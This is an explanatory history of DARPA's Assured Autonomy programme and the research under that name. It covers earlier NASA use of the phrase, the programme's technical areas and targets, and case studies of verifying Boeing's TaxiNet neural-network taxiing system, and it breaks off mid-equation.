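# Assured Autonomy: How the Name of a DARPA Programme Spread into Academic Research

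## The problem and the phrase before 2017

Assured autonomy is a name for research into how engineers can show that self-directing machines are safe, especially machines whose behaviour comes partly from training on data. The name is best known from a programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, presented to prospective bidders in August 2017. Workshops, a report by computer scientists, university centres and a conference later used the same name. The question is whether they make up a research field or mainly share a label that helps to attract and group money. Answering it requires looking at the years before 2017, because the safety problem, most of the methods for tackling it and the phrase itself predate the programme.

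### Fixed designs and learned ones

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as required. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) lists the usual ways engineers gain it: compliance with standards, certification, and verification and validation (checking that the system meets its specification, and that the specification is what people need). An assurance case uses the results as evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start with a broad claim, such as that a car will stop in time, and split it into narrower claims until each one is supported by a test result, an analysis or a proof.

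*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the set of slides that introduced the DARPA programme, compares two car braking systems. The first is brake-by-wire, in which the driver's pedal sends an electrical signal to the brakes. This is a cyber-physical system, meaning software joined to physical equipment that it senses and controls, such as an aircraft or a car. Engineers can write down what the brakes should do for each position of the pedal, test that, and sell a design that stays fixed afterwards. Neema marked it as a system for which they can provide safety assurance. The second system, which he marked as beyond safety assurance, brakes the car on its own to avoid a collision, using a camera, a neural network that interprets the picture, and control software that learns how the car responds.

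The second car contains an autonomous system, a machine that pursues goals with little or no human direction in varying conditions. Its neural network is a learning-enabled component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The two ideas are separate, since a machine can be autonomous and follow only hand-written rules, but their combination disrupts the older practice.

A reviewer can trace each line of an ordinary brake controller's code back to a written requirement. But nobody can write "recognise a pedestrian" as a condition on the pixels of an image, so engineers train a neural network to do it. The trained network consists of numerical weights that no reviewer can read as a set of rules. Testing helps only as far as the tests resemble the conditions of use, and on open roads these include weather, objects and combinations of the two that were absent from the training data.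 A network that does well on familiar inputs may do badly on unfamiliar ones without any sign of trouble.

If the component keeps learning in service, the system on the road will also differ from the one the engineers tested. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Air Force Research Laboratory, concluded that most learning systems would need continuous certification because their performance and limits would drift from those on the original certificate.

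Aviation engineers had reached similar views. *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) describes a NASA workshop in San Diego in January 2016, where participants found that certification standards did not deal adequately with a system's ability to learn. One group pointed out that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, promotes a careful development process more than it produces hard evidence of safety. That has worked very well for airliners, but it's unclear what the equivalent of careful programming would be for a trained network. Two university researchers at the workshop, John Valasek and Eric Johnson, had flown drones with adaptive controllers without attracting extra scrutiny. Valasek said this was because a human could always take over manually, a reassurance that autonomy removes.

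### Why driving more miles is not enough

One could try to do without specifications and simply run the machine until its record speaks for it. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, worked out how much driving that would take. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose that a self-driving car is 20% better, at 0.872. The number of miles $n$ needed to demonstrate the difference is

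$$n=\lambda\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human death rate per mile, $\lambda$ is the car's, and the two $z$ terms set how sure the tester wants to be. For 95% confidence, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, they add up to about 2.49. The answer is 11.3 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 518 years.

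Rare accidents demand so much testing because the comparison depends on counting deaths, and it takes an enormous number of miles to record enough of them. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the safer car about 99. Chance alone moves a count of 99 by roughly ten in either direction, so a difference of 25 is only just convincing.

Neema's first slide about the problem gave the rounded figures of 11 billion miles and 500 years, along with a cost of $6 billion. The miles and years are correct for the question Kalra and Paddock asked, which is a demanding one. Showing only that the car's death rate is no worse than that of human drivers would take the same fleet 275 million miles, or 12.5 years, if nobody died along the way. Reported crashes are far more common than deaths, so showing a 20% improvement in their rate would take only 65 million miles, or three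 years. A larger fleet would finish sooner, though it would have to drive just as many miles. However, the calculation assumes that the car's failure rate stays constant. Each retraining of a network might change that rate, and the miles already driven would then count for less. Kalra and Paddock argued that developers need other evidence alongside test driving, such as simulation, mathematical modelling and tests of chosen scenarios.

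### The methods already in hand

The most ambitious alternative was formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property, for instance that two aircraft using a given pair of controllers never come within some distance of each other. In one common form, model checking, a program searches every state the model can reach for a violation. Tate and colleagues thought such methods indispensable for autonomous decision-making but acknowledged that some systems have too many states to search in a reasonable time. A looser variant simulates the system many times at random and estimates how often it fails. This works on much larger systems but has a version of the RAND problem, since estimating the rate of a rare failure precisely takes a very large number of simulations.

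Where proof before deployment fails, Tate and colleagues recommended runtime assurance, which means watching a system in operation and switching to a trusted backup before it becomes unsafe. The usual pattern is the Simplex architecture, which has a capable but unverified controller, a simpler verified one, and a decision module between them. The module passes on the capable controller's commands while the system is in a safe condition, and hands control to the simpler one when the system nears an unsafe condition. This lets engineers use a capable controller as opaque as a neural network, because the safety argument doesn't depend on understanding it.

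The argument then depends on the rest of the system. Tate and colleagues asked who would guard the guardians, since engineers must verify the monitoring and the switching by some other means. Participants at the NASA workshop repeatedly raised runtime assurance as a way forward, but they also asked how to be sure that the backup takes the system into a truly safe state. A car can often pull over, but an aircraft in flight has no such easy option.

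None of this was new in 2016. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* reports that Schierman had led work on runtime assurance since 2004 at Barron Associates, a small firm whose customers for advanced flight control included the Air Force, the Navy and NASA. The Air Force Research Laboratory was also combining the separate methods. Its slides from about 2016, *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Verifiable Requirements for Complex Systems*, describe assurance cases for autonomy that draw on simulation, testing, formal verification and runtime assurance.

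The Pentagon had already recognised the problem. In May 2015 the Office of the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy for testing and verifying autonomous systems. Neema quoted its statement that testing all possible states and inputs had become "an unachievable goal" and that existing methods were insufficient by themselves. On its Defense Innovation Marketplace page, the Pentagon's working group on autonomy gave reasons for the difficulty, including unpredictable environments and state-space explosion (the number of situations to check multiplies with every variable that engineers add).

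A year later the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of advisers to the Secretary of Defense, made trust the central issue in its study of autonomy. It asked that designers establish a system's trustworthiness at design time, and that people or other machines be able to tell whether the deployed system is still working within its competence. This comes close to what DARPA soon called continual assurance, which engineers give provisionally at design time and then monitor and update in operation. Continual assurance requires an assurance monitor, software that checks during operation whether a learned component's output can be relied on. It might compare the images reaching a camera with those in the training data. The decision module in a Simplex design, by contrast, acts on the state of the vehicle and needs no information about what the network learned.

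Concern about verifying autonomous systems had not yet brought much funding. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2015) put its autonomy research funding for fiscal 2015 at $149 million, of which testing and verification apparently received about $9 million. A small research community was already working on the problem. According to Redfield's *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, a set of slides from the Naval Research Laboratory, researchers had identified 26 open challenges in 2014 and were adding new ones, including deep learning, faster than they solved the old. Assurance cases, proofs and guarded controllers already existed, but researchers had developed them for components that people designed by hand. DARPA's fairly specific opening in 2017 was to find out which of these methods could be made to work for learned components.

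### Who used the words first

NASA was officially using the phrase "assured autonomy" years before DARPA's programme. The head of NASA unveiled a new plan for the agency's aviation research in August 2013, according to the press release *NASA announces new strategic vision for aeronautics research* (2013). An undated NASA article about the plan lists "Assured autonomy for aviation transformation" as the last of six research areas.

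Belcastro (2014), a NASA researcher, used a close variant of the phrase in the title of *Safety-Assured Autonomy Technologies for Future Air Transportation*, a paper for a workshop in January of that year. Waggoner (2015) used the exact phrase in testimony to Congress the following January, *Statement of Dr. Edgar G. Waggoner*. He called assured autonomy one of NASA's "strategic thrusts" and said that autonomous systems would need new methods of verification and certification. NASA used the phrase again in its *Strategic Implementation Plan* (2017), published in the spring, a few months before DARPA's briefing.

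By then some engineers were using the phrase as an ordinary noun, without reference to NASA's plan. One of the four sessions at the 2016 workshop was titled "Managing Key Issues for Assured Autonomy", and Brat and colleagues wrote of current practices for achieving "assured autonomy" as if readers would know the term. Yu Gu, a roboticist at West Virginia University, questioned whether anyone should even attempt assured autonomy in unstructured environments. He told the workshop that he had watched other teams' robots at a competition and could not understand what they were doing.

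So DARPA did not coin the phrase, but NASA may not have either. Someone could easily have combined two such common words earlier, in a document that nobody has connected with either agency. There is also no evidence that DARPA borrowed the name. Neema credited NASA's Ames Research Center for a picture on his slide about assurance cases, which suggests only that he knew of its work on them.

The two agencies also meant different things by the phrase. Most of the near-term work that Waggoner described was about letting drones into ordinary airspace, including how they would detect other aircraft, which radio frequencies they would use, and how a pilot on the ground should see the situation. *ARMD Strategic Thrust 6* (Ballin, 2016), a set of NASA planning slides, covered verification alongside machine perception, the division of roles between people and machines, and the social and economic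 effects of autonomous aircraft. DARPA's programme was narrower but went deeper on learned components. NASA kept its heading, which still appears in its *Strategic Implementation Plan* (2019), two years after DARPA had begun to use the same words.

### Umbrella terms

Scholars who study how science is governed call headings like NASA's "umbrella terms", broad names that group varied research so that funders and researchers can refer to it together. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe such a term as starting out as a "fragile proposal" that several lines of research belong together because they all bear on some public concern. If the proposal catches on, scientists can use its promise to raise money, and they gain some protected room for new approaches. Funders gain a way to deal with research that they could not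 otherwise follow in detail, and a reason to press for practical relevance. Either side can make the proposal, since officials also look for promising work to group under a heading.

Only some of these terms become institutions. Nanotechnology is Rip and Voß's example of success, because it became an established field under that name despite covering a very wide range of techniques. Sustainability research was only partly successful, because rival labels such as "earth system science" and "global change research" were used to organise much the same territory. They also recount Kornelia Konrad's finding that when projects for the 1990s "information superhighway" failed, governments and cities blamed particular circumstances and paid for more projects, without reconsidering the promise itself. Continued funding is thus rather weak evidence that the research under a name is going well.

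For every project, centre and event that used the name "assured autonomy", this account suggests asking what people did under that name, who paid for it, what connected it to DARPA's programme, and what continued after the funding ended.

Asking what people did is necessary because "assured autonomy" can refer to work as different as a proof about a neural network, a drone traffic system and a policy workshop. Knowing who paid for the work helps to distinguish researchers who chose the name themselves from those who adopted it because a funder was using it. The name alone can't establish a link to DARPA, because NASA's thrust had the same name and started years earlier. That link needs separate evidence, such as a contract, a shared member of staff or an explicit acknowledgement.

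It is probably hardest to judge what lasted after the funding ended, and this matters most for telling whether a term names a research field or is only a label. Rip and Voß treat research infrastructure and standing funding schemes as signs that a term has stabilised. For a technical subject like this one, it makes sense to add software that outsiders still use, methods that engineers have adopted, and researchers who keep working on the problem after the grant ends, whether or not they still use the name.

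## The DARPA programme, 2017 to 2022

Sandeep Neema, a programme manager in DARPA's Information Innovation Office, briefed prospective bidders on Assured Autonomy on 15 August 2017, and the agency announced the programme publicly the next day. Neema said the aim was to develop design and analysis methods that would "guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments" for autonomous systems that learn. DARPA planned to do this through continual assurance, which it defines on the programme's web page as assurance of safety and functional correctness that is updated "as the system and its environment evolves".

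In its launch announcement, DARPA (2017) quoted Neema as saying that the assurance methods of the time assumed a system would not learn or change once it entered service. He also preferred safety goals to standards that prescribe how developers must work. With such goals, engineers would state what the system has to achieve and then collect evidence that it does.

DARPA defined learned components broadly to include image classifiers, control policies acquired by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and learned models of how a vehicle moves, because it wanted tools that would work across different kinds of learning. It focused on a narrower range of behaviour. Neema told C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, that he wanted a quantifiable level of assurance "especially around navigation and collision avoidance". Combat decisions were outside the programme. He also warned that comprehensive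 proofs about such complex algorithms are "really hard".

### From a proof to an assurance case

Neema split the work into four technical areas and linked them through what he called conditional evidence. Such evidence supports a safety claim only while stated conditions hold, so something has to keep checking them while the machine runs. A test result for a fixed brake controller, by contrast, supports a safety claim outright, as far as the tests and models are accurate.

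Neema's sample platform was a ship that steers itself, trails another vessel and obeys COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. The example below assumes that the ship has a camera and a neural network that estimates the distance to other vessels. The figures are invented, but the steps from proof to assurance case come from Neema's slides.

The first technical area, design for assurance, covered tools for designing and verifying such a ship before it sails. Nobody can prove that the network always estimates distance correctly, for the same reason that nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels, but an engineer may be able to prove something weaker: if the estimate is never wrong by more than 10% and no other vessel exceeds 30 knots, the steering controller keeps the ship at least 200 metres clear. This conditional evidence concerns a mathematical model of the ship,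 in which the network is treated as a source of bounded error, regardless of how it works inside. Neema also asked for simulations that provoke unexpected behaviour, better test coverage, and tools that generate monitors automatically from the design models. A tool that records the conditions of the proof could also produce the software that checks them.

That software belonged to the second area, assurance monitoring and control. The 30-knot condition is easy to check with radar, but the 10% condition is much harder, because a ship with access to the true distance would not need the network's estimate. A monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the radar and camera readings roughly match, or whether the current images resemble the training data. Images taken in fog may not, and a guard could then slow the ship or switch it to a simpler controller.

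This is the Simplex idea again, with a monitor that also checks the network's inputs. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from programme participant Collins Aerospace, cites an industry standard, ASTM F3269-17, for bounding the flight behaviour of drones with complex functions in this way. The second area also covered safety-aware learning, which tries to prevent bad behaviour earlier. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017), DARPA wanted developers to build safety constraints into the learning process.

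The third area, dynamic assurance, combined the proof and the monitor in an assurance case. Engineers have usually written assurance cases as documents for a reviewer to read before deployment, but DARPA wanted a version that software could re-evaluate during operation. For the ship, the claim "it keeps clear of other vessels" would depend on the proof, and the proof would depend on the monitor's latest reading. If the monitor reported unfamiliar images, confidence in the claim would drop, and the crew or the control software could respond before the ship came close to anything. Neema therefore asked for a formal semantics of assurance cases, meaning exact rules for calculating from the evidence how valid a claim is and how much confidence it deserves.

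The fourth area supplied the platforms, including vehicles, simulators and challenge problems. Neema's ship would first learn to recognise other vessels, then the tactics of a vessel trying to evade it, and finally how both vessels move. The first two phases would end in simulation, and the third in a demonstration on a physical stand-in for the ship. Testing on a real vehicle can reveal conditions that nobody thought to include in the proof, such as spray on the lens.

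How much safety does this chain buy? Call the conditions of the proof $A$. A collision can then happen only if $A$ fails without the monitor noticing, if the monitor triggers the backup and the backup fails, or if the mathematical model was wrong to begin with. So

$$P(\text{collision}) \le P(A\text{ fails unnoticed}) + P(\text{backup takes over and fails}) + P(\text{model is wrong})$$

The proof covers the remaining case, in which the conditions hold and the model is right, and this is probably most of the ship's working life. It does not cover the three terms on the right, which engineers have to estimate, largely by testing. Conditional evidence therefore moves much of the testing from the network to the monitor, the backup and the model. This helps if those parts are easier to test, which seems likely for a simple backup controller but much less certain for a monitor that has to recognise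 unfamiliar images.

### The targets

Neema gave bidders a table of targets for the programme's three phases. He labelled the targets as illustrations and told bidders to propose metrics suited to their own methods. The targets therefore show how much DARPA hoped to achieve, but they were not contractual commitments.

| Measure | Position in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
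| Size of system the tools can verify | 10 or more state dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components of low complexity | 40 dimensions, 2–4 components of medium complexity | 100 dimensions, 4–6 components of high complexity |
| Overhead of monitoring | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
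| Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 of the baseline | 0.01 of the baseline | 0.001 of the baseline |

A state dimension is one of the quantities needed to describe the system at a given moment, such as its speed or heading. Dividing each quantity into just ten ranges and checking every combination would mean $10^{20}$ cases for the 20 dimensions of the first phase and $10^{100}$ for the 100 dimensions of the third. Verification tools avoid this by reasoning about whole regions of states at once, usually with a simplified model. A raw camera image has many thousands of pixels, too many for even 100 dimensions, so the model has to replace the image with something like "an estimate with at most 10% error". Neema asked bidders to explain how they would trade the accuracy of such simplifications against the size of system they could handle.

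Monitoring overhead is the extra load that monitoring puts on the vehicle's computing resources. At 50%, a system that already uses most of its onboard computer lacks the capacity to run the monitor, so this target concerned whether a monitor could be installed.

The target for conditional evidence measures the capacity of the tools more than the safety of the machine. A larger assurance case has more conditions that can fail. If a claim needs all 1,000 items, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of holding at a given time, the chance that they all hold together is only about 37%. Real conditions are not independent, and a good assurance case has some redundancy, but a larger case is stronger only if its structure keeps its claims supported when individual items fail.

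The reduction in physical trials would have mattered most to whoever paid for testing. A thousandth of the baseline is 10 to 100 trials. Neema did not define a trial, though for navigation it would presumably be one run through a scenario.

Taken by themselves, so few trials prove very little. If a vehicle fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, it has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure. The highest failure rate that a tester can't rule out with 95% confidence is then

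$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, 100 with about 3%, and 10,000 with 0.03%. A team that stops at 10 is therefore checking whether the vehicle behaves as the model predicts, rather than measuring how often the vehicle fails, and relies on the model for everything else.

For ten to 100 physical trials to be enough, the important errors in the model would have to show up in those runs, so engineers would have to choose runs where the model is most likely to be wrong. The proof's conditions would also have to cover the serious hazards, or the monitor would have to catch the exceptions, with its miss rate established separately from the trials, perhaps on recorded sensor data. Simulation can supply many cases at low cost, but DARPA wrote at the launch that simulation techniques offered "very little confidence" about rare events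 with severe consequences, the same events that make physical testing so expensive. Ten to 100 trials seems plausible for a slow vehicle in a mapped area that can always stop. It seems unlikely to work on open roads, where nobody has a full list of the conditions.

### How DARPA made three communities work together

The first three technical areas required different specialists: those who prove properties of software and control systems, those who work on machine learning and monitoring, and those who write safety arguments. Conditional evidence is useful only if these specialists cooperate, because the monitor must check the conditions the proof assumes, and the assurance case relies on both the proof and the monitor.

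DARPA wrote collaboration into the terms of the competition. Neema encouraged bidders to submit a single proposal for all three areas. DARPA told those who didn't to expect to join an integrated team after the programme began, and required them to describe how their work would connect with other people's. The specialists in assurance cases were to guide the others and lead the effort to combine their evidence. The programme would also use an associate contractor agreement, a standard way for separate contractors to share information.

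All these teams would work on common platforms. Neema expected to fund two, to show that the methods were not tied to one kind of vehicle, and asked teams to plan for both. An organisation that supplied a platform could not also win work in the other three areas, which kept those who set the problems separate from those who solved them. The platforms had to be unclassified, and the challenge problems unrestricted. This probably mattered a lot to the universities, whose researchers need to publish. DARPA also promised a set of public tools for commercial and military use, which could later be found in one place, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal.

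Much of the integration happened inside individual awards. HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, California, won a contract covering evidence at design time, monitoring in operation and dynamic assurance cases. *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, Karsai's talk about Vanderbilt University's project, also describes an integrated set of tools extending from design into operation. Such arrangements gave researchers from different specialities shared problems and a common vocabulary, which a research field needs. But DARPA was paying for the work, so it is unclear from these awards whether the same people would have worked together without the funding.

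### Money, contractors and dates

DARPA posted the formal solicitation on 18 August 2017, three days after Neema's briefing, and closed it on 19 October. According to HigherGov's *FA875018C0092*, a database entry for the HRL contract, the government received 34 offers. HRL's award in May 2018 was worth $9.96 million over four years.

The programme was of moderate size. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for fiscal 2018, $17.52 million for 2019 and a request for $25.55 million for 2020, a total of about $58.8 million. These figures exclude the last two years of the plan. DARPA attributed the requested increase for 2020 to faster development and tests on several platforms. Its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, which sought systems that could give reasons for their conclusions, had almost the same budget in each of the three years.

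The sum was large, however, compared with earlier spending on this problem. In fiscal 2015, the Pentagon had apparently put about $9 million into all testing and verification of autonomy. A single DARPA programme was now spending well over that each year on the part of the problem that involved learning. Spending on that scale is enough to influence what researchers call their work.

By early 2020 the programme had three platforms, one more than Neema had planned. Boeing ran the tests on aircraft, Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle, and the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center on a military off-road vehicle. Collins Aerospace, the contractor SGT and the University of California, Berkeley, developed methods for the aircraft. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked on the underwater vehicle, and HRL worked on the Army's vehicle. *Assured Learning*, by the software company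 Galois, describes the company's own project under the programme, on verifying learned controllers.

The programme was planned to run for 48 months, from May 2018 to April 2022, in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. The first phase ended roughly on time, but it is less clear when the programme as a whole ended. In May 2022 the website of the Pentagon's operational test office still had a project listing for the programme, which described the main work in the future tense. It named William Martin as project lead, whereas Neema had been programme manager at the start. In June DARPA was still calling the programme "ongoing". According to HigherGov, HRL's contract grew to $12.6 million and its end date moved from May 2022 to September 2024, but the database gives no reason. Some of the work clearly continued past the planned finish, though one contractor's extension doesn't show that the whole programme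 ran two years late.

### What DARPA reported

*Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems*, a DARPA news release from January 2020, describes the results of the first phase. An aircraft detected obstacles and camera faults while taxiing and responded safely, and an underwater vehicle inspected a structure on the seafloor without a map.

HRL's demonstration used the Army's Polaris MRZR, a small off-road vehicle. The researchers used mathematical analysis to identify when the vehicle's neural networks would be unsafe to use, then simulated those circumstances to confirm that they led to unsafe behaviour. They then put their software on the vehicle, which had to follow a planned path and steer around obstacles. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, produced a cloud of points. A learned component sorted these into "ground" and "not ground", which marked potential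 obstacles. DARPA reported that HRL had verified that this method satisfied certain mathematical correctness properties, and that it performed significantly better than a baseline system.

The sequence was sensible because the simulation tested the analysis before anyone relied on it. The choice of task probably helped too, since an engineer can describe the shape of flat ground in equations but not the shape of a pedestrian. The result therefore supports the idea that proofs can cover learned components when the task has a workable specification, but it does not show how often tasks will have one.

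It's hard to tell how far any of this had moved the programme towards its targets, because DARPA gave no figures for state dimensions, monitoring overhead, items of evidence or physical trials. The account was also the funder's own publicity, although Neema said in it that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world use. The second phase was meant to make them more mature, cover more hazards and cope better with changes in the environment.

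No final evaluation against the 2017 targets appears to be public, though DARPA may well have measured them without publishing the results. The nearest thing to an official verdict is DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the call for proposals for a follow-on programme. It credits Assured Autonomy with tools that comprehensively explore a system's behaviour through proof and simulation, monitors and recovery strategies for when learned components deviate from what engineers expect, and a framework for assurance cases. These match Assured Autonomy's first three technical areas quite closely, but DARPA describes them without giving any measurements.

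DARPA reported that the new tools found defects in learned components faster, but that the only way to repair a defect was to retrain the component, with no guarantee that this would remove it. The monitors had also created a problem. DARPA wrote that runtime assurance keeps a system safe, but that brittle learned components cause the system to fall back on recovery so often that it may fail to complete its mission. For example, a ship that stops whenever it detects something unfamiliar may avoid collisions but fail to reach its destination. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the cases in which the proof's conditions have failed.

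DARPA stood to benefit from this account, since the shortcomings of one programme help justify funding the next. Still, the complaint about fallback follows from the design of the method, and an agency has little reason to invent a weakness in work that it paid for. As a remedy, DARPA proposed combining neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program* lists Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Rockwell Collins, which had become part of Collins Aerospace, among those chosen to work on assurance in the new programme. So at least part of the research community continued after its first grant ended, though with money from the same agency.

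### The missing link to systems engineering

Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) made a different criticism in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Ellis and Fiondella were at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, and Wigness worked at the Army Research Laboratory, so the criticism came partly from inside the military. They agreed that Assured Autonomy had advanced formal verification and runtime monitoring, but argued that the remaining gaps would stay unclear unless researchers made "explicit and coordinated efforts" to understand how such methods fit into the wider process of engineering a system.

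Their concern applies, for example, to an official who has to decide whether to buy a self-driving truck. The supplier may offer a proof about the lidar, a monitor for the camera and an assurance case that refers to both. Even if all three are excellent, the official has no way to tell which hazards none of them covers, or which tests to demand at each stage.

Ellis and colleagues tried to provide the missing overview by sorting published techniques according to the stage of an engineering project at which each would help. They took the stages from the V-model, a common diagram that runs down from requirements to detailed design and back up through integration and testing, and grouped them into development, acquisition and sustainment (keeping the system working after delivery). They concluded that most of the research concerned development. This is a rough indication at best, because they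 based it on the number of references in each part of their own survey, which they called preliminary.

The programme's design partly answers the objection. Monitors that run on a deployed vehicle count as sustainment in Ellis and colleagues' own scheme, and DARPA had devoted a whole technical area to them. Neema had also required the design tools to fit into existing engineering workflows. The survey even cites Vanderbilt's work as an example of tools that make it easier to collect evidence over a system's lifetime.

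Those measures help a team building a system with the programme's tools, but they do much less for the buyer, who has to compare evidence from suppliers using different methods and judge how much risk is left. The map does not fully solve this either, since it shows where a technique belongs but not how well it works there. Ellis and colleagues left testing the approach on an actual autonomous system to future work.

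## The aircraft taxiing problem

Several teams applied different methods to the taxiing task from DARPA's first round of tests and published numerical results, making it a detailed example of how these methods work on a real learned component. Boeing supplied the aircraft's system, an experimental prototype named TaxiNet. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its heading and that line (the heading error). A hand-written controller converts these estimates into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

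A few equations can describe the controller and the aircraft's motion, but not the network. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), which examined one version of the taxiing system, describes a network with roughly 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Its input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 values.

### Searching for failures

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes how researchers at Berkeley and Boeing deliberately made TaxiNet fail. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that searches simulations for conditions under which a system breaks its requirements.

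Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The researchers wrote this in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds over time:

$$\Box\,(|\mathrm{CTE}|\le 1.5)$$

Here CTE is the cross-track error and the box means "at every moment". Many of their tests started the aircraft up to 8 metres off the line, where it would break this rule at once, so for those they used a weaker one:

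$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(|\mathrm{CTE}|\le 1.5)$$

The diamond means "at some moment in the first ten seconds". The aircraft has ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the line and must then stay there. Because the rule is exact, a program can check every run against it. VerifAI also calculates by how much each run passed or failed.

The researchers generated the scenes with Scenic, a programming language for describing a range of scenes and how likely each one is. Their program placed the aircraft up to 2,000 metres down the runway and up to 8 metres to either side of the line, pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. It set the time between 6 am and 6 pm and chose from six cloud types, with rain in a third of the scenes. The X-Plane flight simulator then rendered the camera images and moved the aircraft for 30 seconds while TaxiNet steered. Boeing had not told the Berkeley researchers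 which images it had used for training, so they couldn't design scenes to target known gaps in the training data.

In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the weaker requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. Some causes were easy to find. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also failed between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres down the runway, where a second runway crosses the first and obscures its markings.

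On cloudless days, performance also fluctuated through the afternoon, and it was poor between 2 and 3 pm even though the runway was bright and clear. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and then moved across it. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failed cases with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the controller had not caused the failures.

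The search only had to vary the time of day and the clouds to produce the shadow, so nobody had to think of shadows in advance. Adding random noise to pixels would probably never have produced it.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new images from the same simulator. They kept the training set at its original size, so the improvement came from the choice of images.

| Version of the network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
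|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from two difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the crossing runway remained a problem. For the last version, the researchers therefore took 50% of the training scenes from around the crossing, up from 20%, and 35% from the first 400 metres, also up from 20%. The aircraft now rarely left the runway at the crossing, although it still typically strayed several metres from the line there. On the rest of the runway, this version performed worse than the other retrained versions.

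They also added images to an existing training set and trained the network further. For the version that scored 82%, adding more images of the general kind raised the overall score to 85%, but adding only images of the crossing, where the network had failed, lowered it to 73%. This is an example of DARPA's later complaint that retraining offers no guarantee of removing a defect.

The percentages are useful for comparing versions of the network, but they don't predict how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport. Aircraft seldom start a taxi run 8 metres off the line and pointing 30 degrees away from it, and real weather does not follow the proportions in a Scenic program. The researchers' program covered only one runway and left out some conditions, such as snow. Fremont and colleagues said that a 14% failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was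 a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

### Proving something about images

A formal proof holds only under stated conditions, and for a network that takes images, the first obstacle is stating them. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that an engineer would have to define, in terms of pixels, every image that looks like a runway. Most research on verifying such networks had avoided this by checking how much a small amount of noise in a known image could change the output. That approach leaves out lighting and skid marks, which change many pixels at once.

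The other obstacle is size. Katz and colleagues, who were at Stanford, worked with a much smaller network for the same taxiing task. It takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 values. Dividing each value into just two ranges would give $2^{128}$ combinations, about $3\times10^{38}$. The aircraft's position and heading are only two values, and dividing each into 128 ranges gives 16,384 cells, which a computer can check one by one.

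The researchers replaced the camera with a second neural network, called a generator. They collected 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, each labelled with the aircraft's position and heading, and trained the generator to produce a matching image from those two numbers. The generator also takes two extra numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Joining the generator to the original network forms one larger network whose input is four numbers instead of an image.

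For each cell, a verification tool then calculated the smallest and largest steering angle the joined network could produce. The controller steers by the rule

$$\phi=-0.74\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat\theta$$

where $\phi$ is the steering angle in degrees, and $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ are the network's estimates of position in metres and heading in degrees. Suppose that within one cell the estimated position could be anything from 4 to 6 metres, with no heading error. The steering angle would then lie between about −3.0 and −4.4 degrees. The next step uses the equations of motion,

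$$p_{t+1}=p_t+v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi_t$$

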